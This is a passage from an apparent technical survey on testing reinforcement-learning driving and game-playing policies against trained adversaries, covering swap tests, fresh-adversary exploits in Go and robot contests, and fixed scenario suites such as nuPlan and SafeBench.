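Suppose there are n training runs, and let L_ij be the loss of the policy from run i against the adversary from run j. The average cost of facing an unfamiliar adversary is

$$G=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}L_{ij}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L_{ii}$$

A positive G means the policies do worse against other runs' adversaries than against their own. Every policy and every adversary has the same weight in both averages, so general differences in strength cancel out. They don't cancel out in a comparison for a single policy, which may do worse against a borrowed adversary simply because that adversary is stronger.

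The earlier two-danger example shows how much the result depends on luck. One run might end with a driver that keeps a long gap and an adversary that brakes hard, and another with a driver that is ready to swerve and an adversary that cuts in.

| Driver | Adversary from run 1 (brakes) | Adversary from run 2 (cuts in) |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1, long gap | 2% crashes | 30% |
| Run 2, ready to swerve | 25% | 5% |

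The drivers crash in 3.5% of episodes against their own adversaries and 27.5% against each other's, so G is 24 points. Each borrowed adversary happens to be a best response, so the test reveals the whole weakness. But if both runs had ended with a long-gap driver and a braking adversary, all four crash rates would be 2% and G would be zero, even though a cut-in would still cause a crash 30% of the time. Runs that differ only in their random seed can easily miss the same attack.

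Borrowed adversaries can also be too weak to be a useful test. In one experiment in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, a driver crashed in 13.9% of runs against an existing attacker called GOOSE, but in 16.8% of runs in replayed traffic with no attacker. Including a policy trained without adversaries as a control helps, because its crash rate shows how dangerous the borrowed attackers are.

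### Robots trained with one adversary or three

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the swap test on simulated robots that learn to hop or run. Their adversary observes the same things as the robot's controller and can add or subtract up to 0.25 from the controller's motor commands, which range from −1 to 1. In the version with several adversaries, the program picks one at random for each episode, and each adversary learns only from its own episodes. The adversaries get no reward for being different from each other, so any variety comes from their random starting weights and from chance during training.

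The researchers tested each controller against the adversaries from every seed, with 20 trials per pairing. Controllers that had trained with one adversary earned high rewards against it but did very badly against an adversary from any other seed. Controllers that had trained with three adversaries did about as well against adversaries from other seeds as against their own.

The two sets of results are not quite comparable, because each entry for the three-adversary runs is an average over three opponents. If only one of the three did any damage, the entry would show a third of that damage.

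Vinitsky and colleagues also raise the possibility that the adversaries in the three-adversary runs were simply weaker. This is plausible, because the total amount of training was the same and each adversary got only about a third of it. Their reply is that the controllers also did better on a separate set of tests, in which some parts of the robot had unusually high friction and others unusually low friction. These are the average rewards over ten seeds:

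| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training with three adversaries beat training with one by 75% on the Hopper, 7% on the Half-Cheetah and 2% on the Ant, so the reply is convincing for the Hopper and weak for the Ant. It is also indirect, because an adversary that nudges the motors can't reproduce large changes in friction. Testing the controllers from single-adversary runs against the adversaries from three-adversary runs would be more direct. If even those fragile controllers did well, the adversaries would be weak.

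Adding adversaries helped only up to a point. The Hopper's results on the friction tests improved as the number of adversaries rose to three, then generally declined up to the maximum of eleven. ARC's follower had the same problem when its developers went from 25 adversaries to 50. In both cases, the adversaries shared a fixed amount of training.

Vinitsky and colleagues describe the controllers from multi-adversary runs as robust to new adversaries. Those adversaries were new to each controller, but none had trained to defeat it, so the swap test does not measure how much damage an adversary freshly trained against it would do.

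### Driving policies in each other's traffic

The largest driving comparison of this kind comes from the ADV-0 experiments, which use recorded Waymo traffic in the MetaDrive simulator. The experiments compare driving policies trained in five ways. One group trained in replayed traffic, one with a heuristic attacker, and one with CAT, a 2023 method that considers several possible paths for a nearby vehicle and favours those likely to cause a collision. The other two groups trained with ADV-0, one with an attacker that only selects harmful paths and the other with the full method, in which the attacker also learns. SAGE, another attack method, was used only to generate test traffic.

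Each crash rate is an average over six reinforcement learning algorithms, with five seeds for each:

| Drivers trained with | Replay | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% |
| ADV-0, selection only | 16.7% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 23.9% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% |
| Heuristic attacker | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% |
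| Replay only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% |

The ADV-0 test traffic comes from the selection-only attacker, so the 28.9% loss was not measured against the learning attacker that the full-method drivers trained with, let alone a freshly trained one.

Drivers trained with the full method crashed least in every kind of traffic. Compared with CAT-trained drivers, their crash rate was 4.3 points lower in ADV-0 traffic and 4.2 to 4.4 points lower in the other three kinds of adversarial traffic. The improvement seems to be general, at least across these attackers, because drivers that had only learned to handle ADV-0's attacks should have had their largest advantage in ADV-0 traffic.

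The crash rates don't support the paper's further conclusion that drivers trained with other methods often do well against their own attacks and worse against unfamiliar ones. In heuristic traffic, drivers trained with the heuristic attacker crashed more often than CAT-trained drivers, and in CAT traffic the two groups were almost equal. Across the selection-only, CAT and heuristic groups, the average crash rate is 30.3% in their own traffic and 29.6% in each other's. G is slightly negative, so there is no sign of overfitting to one attack method.

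This may be because the attackers are similar. ADV-0 and CAT both select from candidate paths for a nearby vehicle, so a driver that can handle one may be well prepared for the other. The test may also leave out the most dangerous form of the heuristic attack, since PPO drivers trained only in replayed traffic crashed in 38.1% of runs in heuristic traffic, compared with 69.6% for a PPO driver in the attack experiment described earlier.

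Letting the attacker learn reduced the drivers' average crash rate in ADV-0 traffic from 31.7% to 28.9% across six algorithms, but most of that reduction came from TD3, where the rate fell from 42.3% to 32.3%. The average reduction for the other five algorithms was 1.3 percentage points.

Fine-tuning with ADV-0 also reduced crashes for two existing planners, PlanTF and SMART, which had first been trained on recorded driving. PlanTF's crash rate fell by 12.7 points in ADV-0 traffic and by an average of 10.7 points in CAT, SAGE and heuristic traffic. SMART's fell by 12.0 and 10.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore carried over to attackers not used in fine-tuning.

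### A comparison that does find overfitting

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, introduced SAGE and got a different result. SAGE starts from a model of natural traffic and fine-tunes two copies of it, one mainly for aggressive behaviour and one mainly for realism. It then blends their parameters:

$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}$$

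Raising λ makes the traffic more aggressive without further training. The attack success rate rose from 16% at the realistic end to 76% at the aggressive end against a car that replays its recorded path, and from 11% to 28% against a driver that could react. SAGE gradually makes attacks more aggressive and more frequent during driver training. It fits the attacks to the current driver, but the two copies of the traffic model come from earlier, offline training.

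Nie and colleagues tested four groups of drivers in three kinds of traffic:

| Drivers trained with | SAGE traffic | CAT traffic | Rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 31% crashes | 30.7% | 33.4% |
| CAT | 37% | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| Rule-based attacks | 33% | 34.8% | 29.3% |
| Replay only | 44% | 45.4% | 46.1% |

Each adversarially trained group had the lowest crash rate in its own kind of traffic. On average, the three groups crashed in 30.0% of runs in their own traffic and 34.6% in each other's, so G is 4.6 points.

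The clearest case is CAT, whose drivers had a crash rate 9.1 percentage points higher under rule-based attacks than in CAT traffic. For drivers trained only in replayed traffic, the difference was 0.7 points, so the rule-based attacks were hardly more dangerous in general. The remaining 8.4 points suggest that the CAT-trained drivers had adapted to CAT's particular attacks.

SAGE and ADV-0 come from overlapping groups of researchers, who used the same simulator and traffic recordings. One comparison shows modest overfitting and the other shows none. The SAGE crash rates vary by about 2 to 5 points across repeated runs, so chance could explain part of this difference. In both comparisons, any performance lost to an unfamiliar attack method was small compared with the gain from adversarial training. Neither comparison includes a purpose-trained attacker, so the results don't show that the policies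 would perform as well against one.

Low crash rates can also come from timid driving. In SAGE traffic, drivers trained with rule-based attacks crashed only slightly more often than SAGE-trained drivers (33% compared with 31%), but they completed less of the route on average (50% compared with 69%) and drove about a third more slowly. ARC's follower at 585 metres is an extreme case of timid driving.

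### When a borrowed attacker is the stronger one

In another ADV-0 experiment, the attacker tuned against the kind of driver being tested caused fewer crashes than attackers tuned against other kinds, though it would be expected to cause more. The researchers fine-tuned six versions of their traffic model, each against drivers trained with a different algorithm, and used all six to attack one driver trained with PPO. The version tuned against PPO drivers caused crashes in 39.1% of runs, the lowest rate of the six. The highest rate was 42.0%, from the version tuned against drivers trained with GRPO. Without fine-tuning, the model caused crashes in 36.3% of runs.

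The PPO-tuned attacker was therefore at least 2.8 points short of a best response, provided that all six have the same limits. Fine-tuning apparently made the attackers more dangerous to drivers in general, rather than teaching them to exploit this driver's own faults. Fresh-adversary tests should therefore include borrowed attackers among the candidates, since trying them takes almost no effort and one of them may turn out to be the strongest.

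The 12,800 simulations that checked ADV-0's scoring shortcut also show how much a search fitted to the driver can raise the crash rate. The researchers tested the driver at four points during its training against all 32 candidate paths in each traffic situation. A randomly chosen path caused a crash in 31% of cases, compared with 54% for the path that most reduced the driver's return and 57% for a path chosen only for its likelihood of collision.

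These rates are far above the 28.9% in the cross-test, although part of the difference may come from drivers that were only a quarter or halfway through training. The search is closer to a fresh-adversary test than a swap is, because the program picks each path for its effect on the current driver. But the paths come from the training attacker's traffic model, and an attacker trained from scratch against the finished driver might find paths that this model would rarely generate.

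### One round of adversarial world modelling

In July 2026, the lead researchers behind SAGE published a method that trains an attacker against one planner and then uses it to train the next. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, call it Adversarial World Modeling, or AWM. Their starting point is Plan-R1, a planner that builds the car's path from a vocabulary of 1,024 short movements, much as a language model builds text from words. A second network, the world model, predicts the movements of all the other road users in the same way. AWM turns some of those road users into attackers:

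1. Freeze the old planner, Plan-R1.
2. For each scene, simulate normal traffic and score the nearby road users by how much they threaten the car. Choose one attacker, and add a second if a learned filter predicts that the pair will do more damage.
3. Train the attackers to reduce the planner's utility, which combines progress, comfort and safety.
4. Freeze the attackers and train a new planner, starting from the old one. It practises in normal traffic, with one attacker and with two, and training puts extra weight on the attack where it does worst relative to the old planner.

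There is no second round in which attackers learn to exploit the new planner.

With two attackers, it is hard to tell which one caused the damage. AWM finds out by running the scene again with one of them behaving normally. If A is the set of attackers and U(A) is the planner's utility when they attack, attacker i gets the credit

$$\Delta_i=U(A\setminus\{i\})-U(A)$$

For example, if utility is 0.90 with both attackers and 0.97 when attacker i drives normally, attacker i's credit is 0.07. The attackers also share a reward for their joint effect, since a car that blocks an escape route may do no harm alone.

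Nie and colleagues chose a single round partly for stability. When they alternated updates to the planner and attackers, training took 2.35 times as much computation and one of three runs failed. In an ADV-0 experiment with TD3, however, continued updates to the attacker worked better. Drivers trained against an attacker that was tuned once against the initial driver and then frozen crashed in 37.8% of runs, averaged over the five kinds of test traffic. The rate was 34.4% for drivers trained only in replayed traffic and 25.5% with the full method, in which the attacker kept learning. AWM may avoid the problem with frozen attackers because it starts from a capable planner, so its attackers have more subtle faults to learn from.

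### Testing seven planners with AWM traffic

The researchers tested seven planners on difficult scenes from nuPlan, a planning benchmark that scores driving out of 100. Each planner drove once in normal simulated traffic and once with AWM attackers.

| Planner | Normal traffic | AWM attackers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-R1 (old planner) | 75.86 | 71.71 | −4.15 |
| AWM-Planner (new planner) | 77.67 | 74.53 | −3.14 |
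| PLUTO | 76.63 | 73.60 | −3.03 |
| PlanTF | 69.62 | 66.89 | −2.73 |
| Diffusion Planner | 70.81 | 68.10 | −2.71 |
| IDM+MOBIL | 55.64 | 53.21 | −2.43 |
| PDM-Closed | 65.45 | 64.20 | −1.25 |

This is close to a fresh-adversary test for Plan-R1, because AWM trains its attackers against a frozen copy of that planner. Plan-R1 also lost the most. AWM did not use the last five planners in the table to train the attackers, so for them this is a swap test. Their losses show that the attacks work on other planners too.

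AWM's procedure trains attackers only against the old planner, so the new planner's loss of 3.14 points measures how well those attacks transfer to it. The figure is not an estimate of the weakness that remains after adversarial training. To get that estimate, the researchers would have to freeze the new planner and run steps 2 and 3 again.

The result is mixed even as a measure of transfer. The new planner had the highest score of any planner under attack, and its score dropped about a quarter less than the old planner's. But it dropped more than the score of any of the five planners that had never trained against AWM. The new planner may have inherited some of the old one's weaknesses, since training started from the old planner and kept the new one's behaviour in normal traffic similar to it.

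The attacks mostly slowed the planners down or brought other vehicles too close, rather than causing collisions. The new planner lost fewer points mainly because its time-to-collision score fell by 2.6 points, compared with 6.3 for the old planner. Its collision-avoidance score fell more than the old planner's (1.8 points versus 0.9), although a difference this small could be due to chance.

The simulator also blocked many of the attacks with a feasibility check, which substituted normal driving for any move that was physically implausible, left the road or hit a static object. About half of all proposed moves failed the check, compared with 6% in normal traffic. The check keeps the adversary class reasonable, but the scores therefore reflect attackers that could only partly carry out what they had learned. Attackers trained with the check in place might have found more damaging moves that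 pass it.

### When an old attacker is still a good test

An attacker trained against an old planner should remain effective if the new planner behaves almost identically. Nie and colleagues prove a version of this. Let π₀ be the old planner, π₁ the new one and α̂ the frozen attacker. Let δ be the largest difference between the two planners' action probabilities in any situation, measured as total variation distance. For any fixed attacker, replacing π₀ with π₁ changes the expected loss by at most Λδ, where Λ is a constant that depends on the length of the episode. It follows that

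$$W(\pi_1)-L(\pi_1,\hat\alpha)\;\le\;\big[W(\pi_0)-L(\pi_0,\hat\alpha)\big]+2\Lambda\delta$$

The left side is the attacker's shortfall against the new planner, and the bracket is its shortfall against the old one. Λδ appears twice because the frozen attacker's damage and the worst possible damage can each change by that much.

The bound is useful only for very small changes. Without discounting, Λ equals H(H + 1) times the largest utility possible in a single step, where H is the number of decisions in an episode. The added term is then smaller than the full range of possible losses only if δ is below 1/(H + 1). For 16 decisions, that means the planners' action probabilities may differ by no more than about 6% in any situation. Step 4, however, is meant to change how the planner responds under attack, and AWM's penalty on average departures from the old planner in normal traffic doesn't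 enforce such a limit. The theorem therefore gives little assurance that the old attackers are still a hard test for the new planner.

Two other results suggest that they aren't. In short simulations outside the full benchmark, utility was about 0.984 in normal traffic. It fell by 0.017 against the attackers used in training and by 0.035 against a held-out version of AWM. The larger drop looks like overfitting, but the held-out attackers may be stronger, and there are no matching figures for the old planner to rule this out. The drop of 0.035 also implies a utility of about 0.949, which is hard to reconcile with another comparison in the paper, where the new planner's utility against a held-out AWM is 0.980.

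The other result needs no new training. Nie and colleagues had AWM generate four versions of each attack and kept the one that hurt the planner most. The average loss of utility nearly quadrupled, from 0.0064 to 0.0242, and the traffic stayed about as realistic by most of their measures. Ordinary AWM attacks are therefore much weaker than those the same network can produce, even before it is retrained against the new planner.

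## Evidence from simulated robots and board games

Researchers have trained new adversaries against frozen policies far more often in games than on simulated roads. Game results are also easier to interpret, because the games are mostly zero-sum and nobody has to decide whether a crash was avoidable. Many of the tested agents learned by self-play, training against copies or older versions of themselves. Self-play in a competitive game is a form of co-training because the opponents are trying to win, so one might expect it to remove exploitable weaknesses.

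### An opponent that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked agents that another group had trained by self-play in contests between simulated robots. In one contest, You Shall Not Pass, a human-shaped runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The others were a penalty shootout and two versions of sumo wrestling, one with human-shaped robots and one with four-legged robots. The agents had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps.

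The researchers froze each agent and trained five adversaries against it for 20 million steps each. Each adversary therefore trained for less than 3% as many steps as the agent had. The full attack took more training, because the five adversaries together used 7% to 15% as many steps as the agent, and the researchers had also tried 100 random combinations of settings on two of the contests.

The best adversary in You Shall Not Pass stopped the runner in 86% of contests, compared with 47% for the blocker from the runner's own training. It never stood up, but lay contorted on the ground while the runner fell over without touching it. The runner's network receives the positions of its opponent's joints as input, and these evidently disrupted the runner's control of its own body. When Gleave and colleagues replaced them with fixed, typical values, the runner won 99% of contests against the same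 adversary. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the falls, because an opponent that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time.

Other agents were harder to beat. A human-shaped sumo wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so the adversary couldn't lie down. Against two of the three wrestlers, it won 62% and 45% of contests, less often than the best existing self-play opponent, so the existing opponents gave the tighter lower bound in those cases. The attack did poorly in four-legged sumo, where the adversary controls 15 joint positions rather than 24. Gleave and colleagues think the smaller number explains the difference, although the two kinds of robot differ in other ways.

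They then tried to repair the runner by training it further against its best adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But when they froze the repaired runner and trained another adversary against it, the new one won at least as often as the first had before the repair. The overfitting gap was therefore at least about 77 percentage points. The new adversary also lay on the ground, but it won by tripping the runner.

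The repair also damaged ordinary play. A runner trained only against the adversary could no longer deal with a normal blocker. A version trained against both still lost 57% of contests to the normal blocker, up from 48%, and a new adversary beat it too.

This was one round of repair against one fixed adversary, so it provides little evidence about more thorough co-training. Gleave and colleagues saw some progress, since the second adversary had to touch the runner to win. They suggested that many rounds, with a growing collection of opponents, might work better.

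### Paying for more opponents

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested part of that suggestion. They trained a main agent against n opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. Training alternated between improving the opponents against the fixed agent and improving the agent against all the fixed opponents. Each opponent trained for as many steps as the main agent, whereas the adversaries in ARC shared a fixed amount of training. Total training was therefore n + 1 times the agent's own.

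For each setting, Czempin and Gleave trained five agents for 25 million steps. They then froze the agents and trained three new adversaries against each for up to 50 million steps. They scored each agent by how much training an adversary needed before it started winning. A higher score means the agent's weaknesses are harder to find.

One of their two games was Laser Tag, in which players move around a grid with obstacles, gaining a point for hitting the opponent with a beam and losing one for being hit. An average return above zero therefore means that the adversary is winning. Adversaries reached this level after fewer than 15 million steps on average against self-play agents, but needed almost twice as many against agents that had trained with 80 opponents.

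Training one agent with 80 opponents took about 2 billion steps in total, compared with 25 million for self-play. The defence therefore used about 80 times as much training to roughly double the attacker's work. Populations of 20, 40 and 60 opponents also helped, but the results were noisy and the gains shrank as the population grew.

Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the agents from large populations too. Adversaries attacking self-play agents got worse on average after about 20 million steps. This made self-play look like the better defence by the end of the test, but the decline doesn't make the frozen agents any safer, because a tester can save each adversary at its strongest point. Some self-play agents were beaten quickly, while others were hard to beat.

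The second game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, one of which is the target. The defender knows which one and tries to stay close to it, while the aggressor has to work out the target from the defender's movements. In the original game, new adversaries found no successful attack. Czempin and Gleave then let each player send one of 50 symbols to the other at every step. The symbols don't affect the rules or the rewards, and a perfect player would ignore them. With the symbols added, new adversaries playing as the defender got almost twice as much reward against a self-play aggressor as the defender it had trained with.

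Training the aggressor against just two opponents removed most of this weakness. Adversaries had to train for at least as long as the aggressor had before they gained any advantage, and after twice as long their advantage was still small. Using 4, 8 or 16 opponents did not clearly help further. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends mainly on how many distinct strategies a game allows. Simple Push allows only a few, while Laser Tag allows many variations.

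Attacker training time is a useful score when every agent eventually loses, because final win rates might be almost identical. But it depends on the attacker's learning algorithm and settings, and an average can hide an early success. Suppose three adversaries start winning against one agent after 5, 20 and 35 million steps, and three others start winning against a second agent after 18, 19 and 20 million. The first agent has the higher average, 20 million compared with 19 million, but its weakness is easier to find for anyone who can run three attacks at once. Reporting the fastest success alongside the average would show this.

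### Repairs that worked for three seeds out of five

In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) used an attacker that makes small changes to a robot's motor commands as it drives to a goal, to steer it to a different one. This attack is closer to the disturbing forces used by Pinto and colleagues than to a hostile vehicle.

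The researchers tried three kinds of adversarial training. Training the robot's controller and the attacker together from scratch failed, as did training a new controller against a finished attacker. Training a finished controller further against a finished attacker worked for three of the five random seeds. Averaged over all five, the attacker reached its goal 6.0 times per episode, down from 10.8, while the robot reached its own goal 5.7 times, up from 1.0. Without an attack, the robot reached its goal 9.4 times after the extra training, down from 11.5.

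Lee and colleagues then trained new attackers against all five repaired controllers. These attackers struggled to learn effective attacks against the three controllers that had improved, but the other two remained vulnerable. In this experiment, unlike in You Shall Not Pass, success against the training adversary did predict success against a new one. This may be because the attacker can change only two numbers, one for moving forwards or backwards and one for turning, which leaves few fundamentally different attacks to discover.

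Five driving policies co-trained by the same method with different seeds may range from robust to badly exploitable. A developer who tests one of them against a fresh adversary learns little about the other four, and so has to test the policy that will be deployed.

The three successful controllers also gave many more commands at the limits of their range than before, such as full forward or full reverse. Lee and colleagues had found that controllers that did this were naturally harder to attack, but they warn that it wears out machinery. A car that constantly switched between full throttle and full braking would be unacceptable however well it resisted attack.

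### Strong and weak attackers in Diplomacy

The strength of the attacker can change which policy looks safest. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) describes agents trained for a version of Diplomacy without negotiation, in which seven players simultaneously move armies on a map of Europe. The researchers measured exploitability by having one attacker play against six copies of a frozen agent. An attacker only as good as the agent would score one-seventh on average, or 14.3%.

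These attackers search for good moves rather than training a new network. On each turn, the attacker samples several sets of moves that the six copies might make, then picks the one of its own candidate moves that does best against them. The weaker attacker takes its candidates from a model of human play and judges the outcomes with a network from an unrelated training run. The stronger one also considers moves the frozen agent would suggest, and judges the outcomes with the frozen agent's network.

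The table gives each attacker's score above one-seventh, in percentage points, when it sampled four sets of moves per turn.

| How the agent trained | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| IBR: learned to beat its latest version | 12.9 | 34.1 |
| FPPI-2: learned to beat a mixture of its past versions | 14.0 | 41.1 |
| FPPI-1: learned to imitate the average of its past best responses | 26.2 | 36.4 |

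Against the weaker attacker, FPPI-2 looked almost as safe as IBR and much safer than FPPI-1, but it was the most exploitable of the three against the stronger attacker. FPPI-2 was also the best agent in ordinary matches, so neither those matches nor the tests with the weaker attacker revealed this weakness. An even stronger attacker might change the order again.

The weaker attacker also made training look more effective than it was. Its success declined as the agents trained, while the strongest attack that Anthony and colleagues found worked about as well at the end of training as it had earlier. A driving developer who tracked progress with one adversary that took little compute to train could also overestimate how much training had helped.

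### Nine rounds of training in Go

The most thorough experiments use Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. The target is KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. Before each move, it uses a neural network to search possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in "visits", and KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits per move.

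*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateur players. It gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then captures the ring, which KataGo fails to protect. The adversary trained only against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 visits.

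KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the ring attack to the program's training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its practice games began from these positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The new versions defended well against the original adversary.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against these versions and against two Go AIs of their own. One had gone through nine rounds of adversarial training. The other used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, and had no adversarial training.

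| Frozen program | New adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring attack, continued from the training adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring attack, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
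| After nine rounds | Ring attack, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exposed a new kind of weakness. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Training the adversary behind the attack took 6% as much compute as training the KataGo network it beat. The attack was less effective when KataGo searched more.

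The ring attacks show that KataGo hadn't fully learned to defend against even the weakness it had practised against. The new versions differ in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, which hardly matters to a human defender. In February 2024 the developer added positions from two of the new adversaries, including the gift attack, to KataGo's training. The researchers still found another ring attack that won more than half its games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

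The nine-round experiment is the closest of these to adversarial co-training in driving. In each round, the researchers trained the program until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, with ordinary self-play making up 82% of its games to preserve its general ability. They then froze the program and trained the adversary to beat it. The final program lost a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had trained against. The ninth adversary, trained after the program was finished, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

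Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary that had played no part in the nine rounds. It used less than 5% as much computing as the program and won 81% of games when the program searched with 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. That 4% probably makes the program look safer than it is, because the ninth adversary won 42% of games even when the program had 16 times as much search. If extra search doesn't weaken the program, a best response at 4,096 visits would win at least 42% of games, 38 percentage points more than the separate adversary won.

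A similar shortfall occurred during the nine rounds, when three of the intermediate programs looked robust because the adversaries trained against them won relatively few games. The final adversary beat all three programs, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck in training. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing as the defence. Driving methods that split training evenly between the driver and its adversary may therefore train the adversary too little.

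### Results from newer games

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found similar weaknesses in other games. *VGC-Bench* (2025) covers competitive Pokémon, where players choose a team and pick their moves simultaneously. The researchers froze their four strongest agents, one for each size of team collection, and trained a new adversary against each. The adversaries started as imitators of human players and, after 3 million steps, won about 100% of games against all four agents. The best of the agents had won all five of its matches against an intermediate human player and some against a player who had qualified for the world championships. Strong human players could also learn to beat it after enough games.

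*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the test to the fighting game Street Fighter, training new adversaries against frozen agents until the adversaries stop improving. An agent trained only in the single-player game was easier to exploit than almost all the agents trained in two-player competition. Competitive training therefore seems to help, but the agents it produced were still exploitable.

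People can also search for weaknesses. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes a 20-game match between the Stratego program Ataraxos and one of the best players in the game's history. The match lasted three weeks so that he could study the program between games, and he knew that it wouldn't adapt to him. A skilled person may need far fewer games than a learning program to spot a pattern, as happened in Pokémon. But 20 games can't rule out a weakness like KataGo's, which human players had not exposed before a program found it.

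A check that takes much less compute than training a fresh adversary can catch severe overfitting. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), two agents learned by playing against each other. Between training episodes 8,000 and 12,000, one agent's win rate against an opponent that moved at random fell from 73.5% to 21.6%. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50%, so the problem wasn't visible in the usual training record. In a zero-sum game, an agent at Nash equilibrium does at least as well against a random opponent as against its partner. The final pair therefore can't be at Nash equilibrium, as the paper claims, unless many of the games the agent didn't win against the random opponent were draws. Running a co-trained driver in traffic that acts at random would reveal this kind of collapse before anyone trained a fresh adversary.

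### Applying the results to driving

A driving policy that has learned to handle one adversary may still have the same weakness in a slightly different form, or a different weakness. The runner, KataGo, and the ARC follower that trained against one fixed adversary all had this problem. The controllers that Lee and colleagues repaired successfully are an exception, but their attacker had very few options.

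Physical limits may make some driving policies harder to exploit than these game agents. ARC's lead car controls only its own acceleration, whereas the adversary that defeated the runner could move its whole body. Adversaries with fewer options also struggled in four-legged sumo and in Simple Push without the symbols. This protection could disappear in dense traffic. If a policy observes four numbers for each vehicle (two for position and one each for heading and speed), an adversary that controls six vehicles influences 24 numbers, as many as the human-shaped robot has joint positions. The comparison is rough because vehicles can't change these numbers as freely as a robot moves its limbs.

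The need to cooperate can make driving policies easier to exploit. A driver who trusts others to stay in their lanes makes better progress but is easier to attack, so driving well among ordinary drivers can conflict with driving well against the worst opponent. Go has no such conflict. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games partly because even an optimal driving policy may be exploitable. Czempin and Gleave add that agents from cooperative settings may be easier to exploit because they have learned to work with others. For example, a car that lets others out of a side road could get stuck behind an endless stream of them. Making the car yield less often would fix this but leave other drivers worse off.

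Win rates in games aren't comparable with crash rates, because some crashes are unavoidable. KataGo could clearly have played better when it lost to an adversary that amateurs can beat. The runner's falls were also avoidable, since it succeeds 99% of the time with fixed observations.

The game results also suggest that driving tests may need much larger attack budgets. One of the Tartu policies trained by self-play on 630 years of simulated driving. An adversary given 3% of that, the share that Gleave and colleagues needed, would train for about 19 simulated years. The 10 million steps that Qiu and colleagues gave each adversary would amount to less than 12 simulated days at the Tartu simulator's ten steps per second. Nobody knows whether the necessary budget grows in proportion to the policy's training, but a short attack that fails against such a policy would be weak evidence that the policy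 is safe.

An adversary's training time is a reasonable estimate of the effort a deliberate attacker would need, but it doesn't measure how often a weakness comes up in ordinary traffic. For example, an adversary might need 30 million steps to discover a badly timed merge that commuters make every morning.

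## What fixed scenario suites show

Most published results for driving policies come from fixed scenario suites, not from trained adversaries. The shared scenes make scores easy to compare and reproduce, but a good score is weak evidence that a policy is hard to exploit, because the traffic doesn't learn to defeat it.

### Three kinds of suite

nuPlan builds its scenes from recorded driving. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, describe a dataset of about 1,300 hours from four cities, sorted into 75 types of situation. Each test lasts 15 seconds. In the non-reactive mode, the other vehicles replay the recording. In the reactive mode, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that keeps a vehicle in its lane at a safe distance from the one ahead. The score out of 100 combines progress, comfort, speed and time to collision,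 and falls to zero for a scene in which the car causes a crash. Researchers usually test on a selection of scenes, such as Val14, which has 1,118 mostly ordinary ones.

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduces InterPlan, which adds hand-designed hazards to nuPlan recordings. It has 80 scenes, ten for each of eight types, including construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. In the lane-change scenes, some drivers brake as soon as the tested car enters their lane, while others react only once it has fully merged.

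*SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) is a platform that stores scenes earlier searches found to be dangerous. The researchers took eight situations from a US road safety regulator's list of common lead-ups to crashes and designed ten routes for each. Four programs then searched for dangerous versions, in some cases by attacking a stand-in driver trained in ordinary traffic. The researchers ran four learned drivers through the 3,140 resulting scenes and kept the 2,352 in which at least two drivers crashed.

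### Repeatable tests and visible failures

Guo and colleagues note that scripted scenes are popular partly because they are reproducible and easy for regulators to audit. But the outcome of a repeated scene can vary with the random seed, so Sisask and colleagues ran every route in the CARLA simulator three times.

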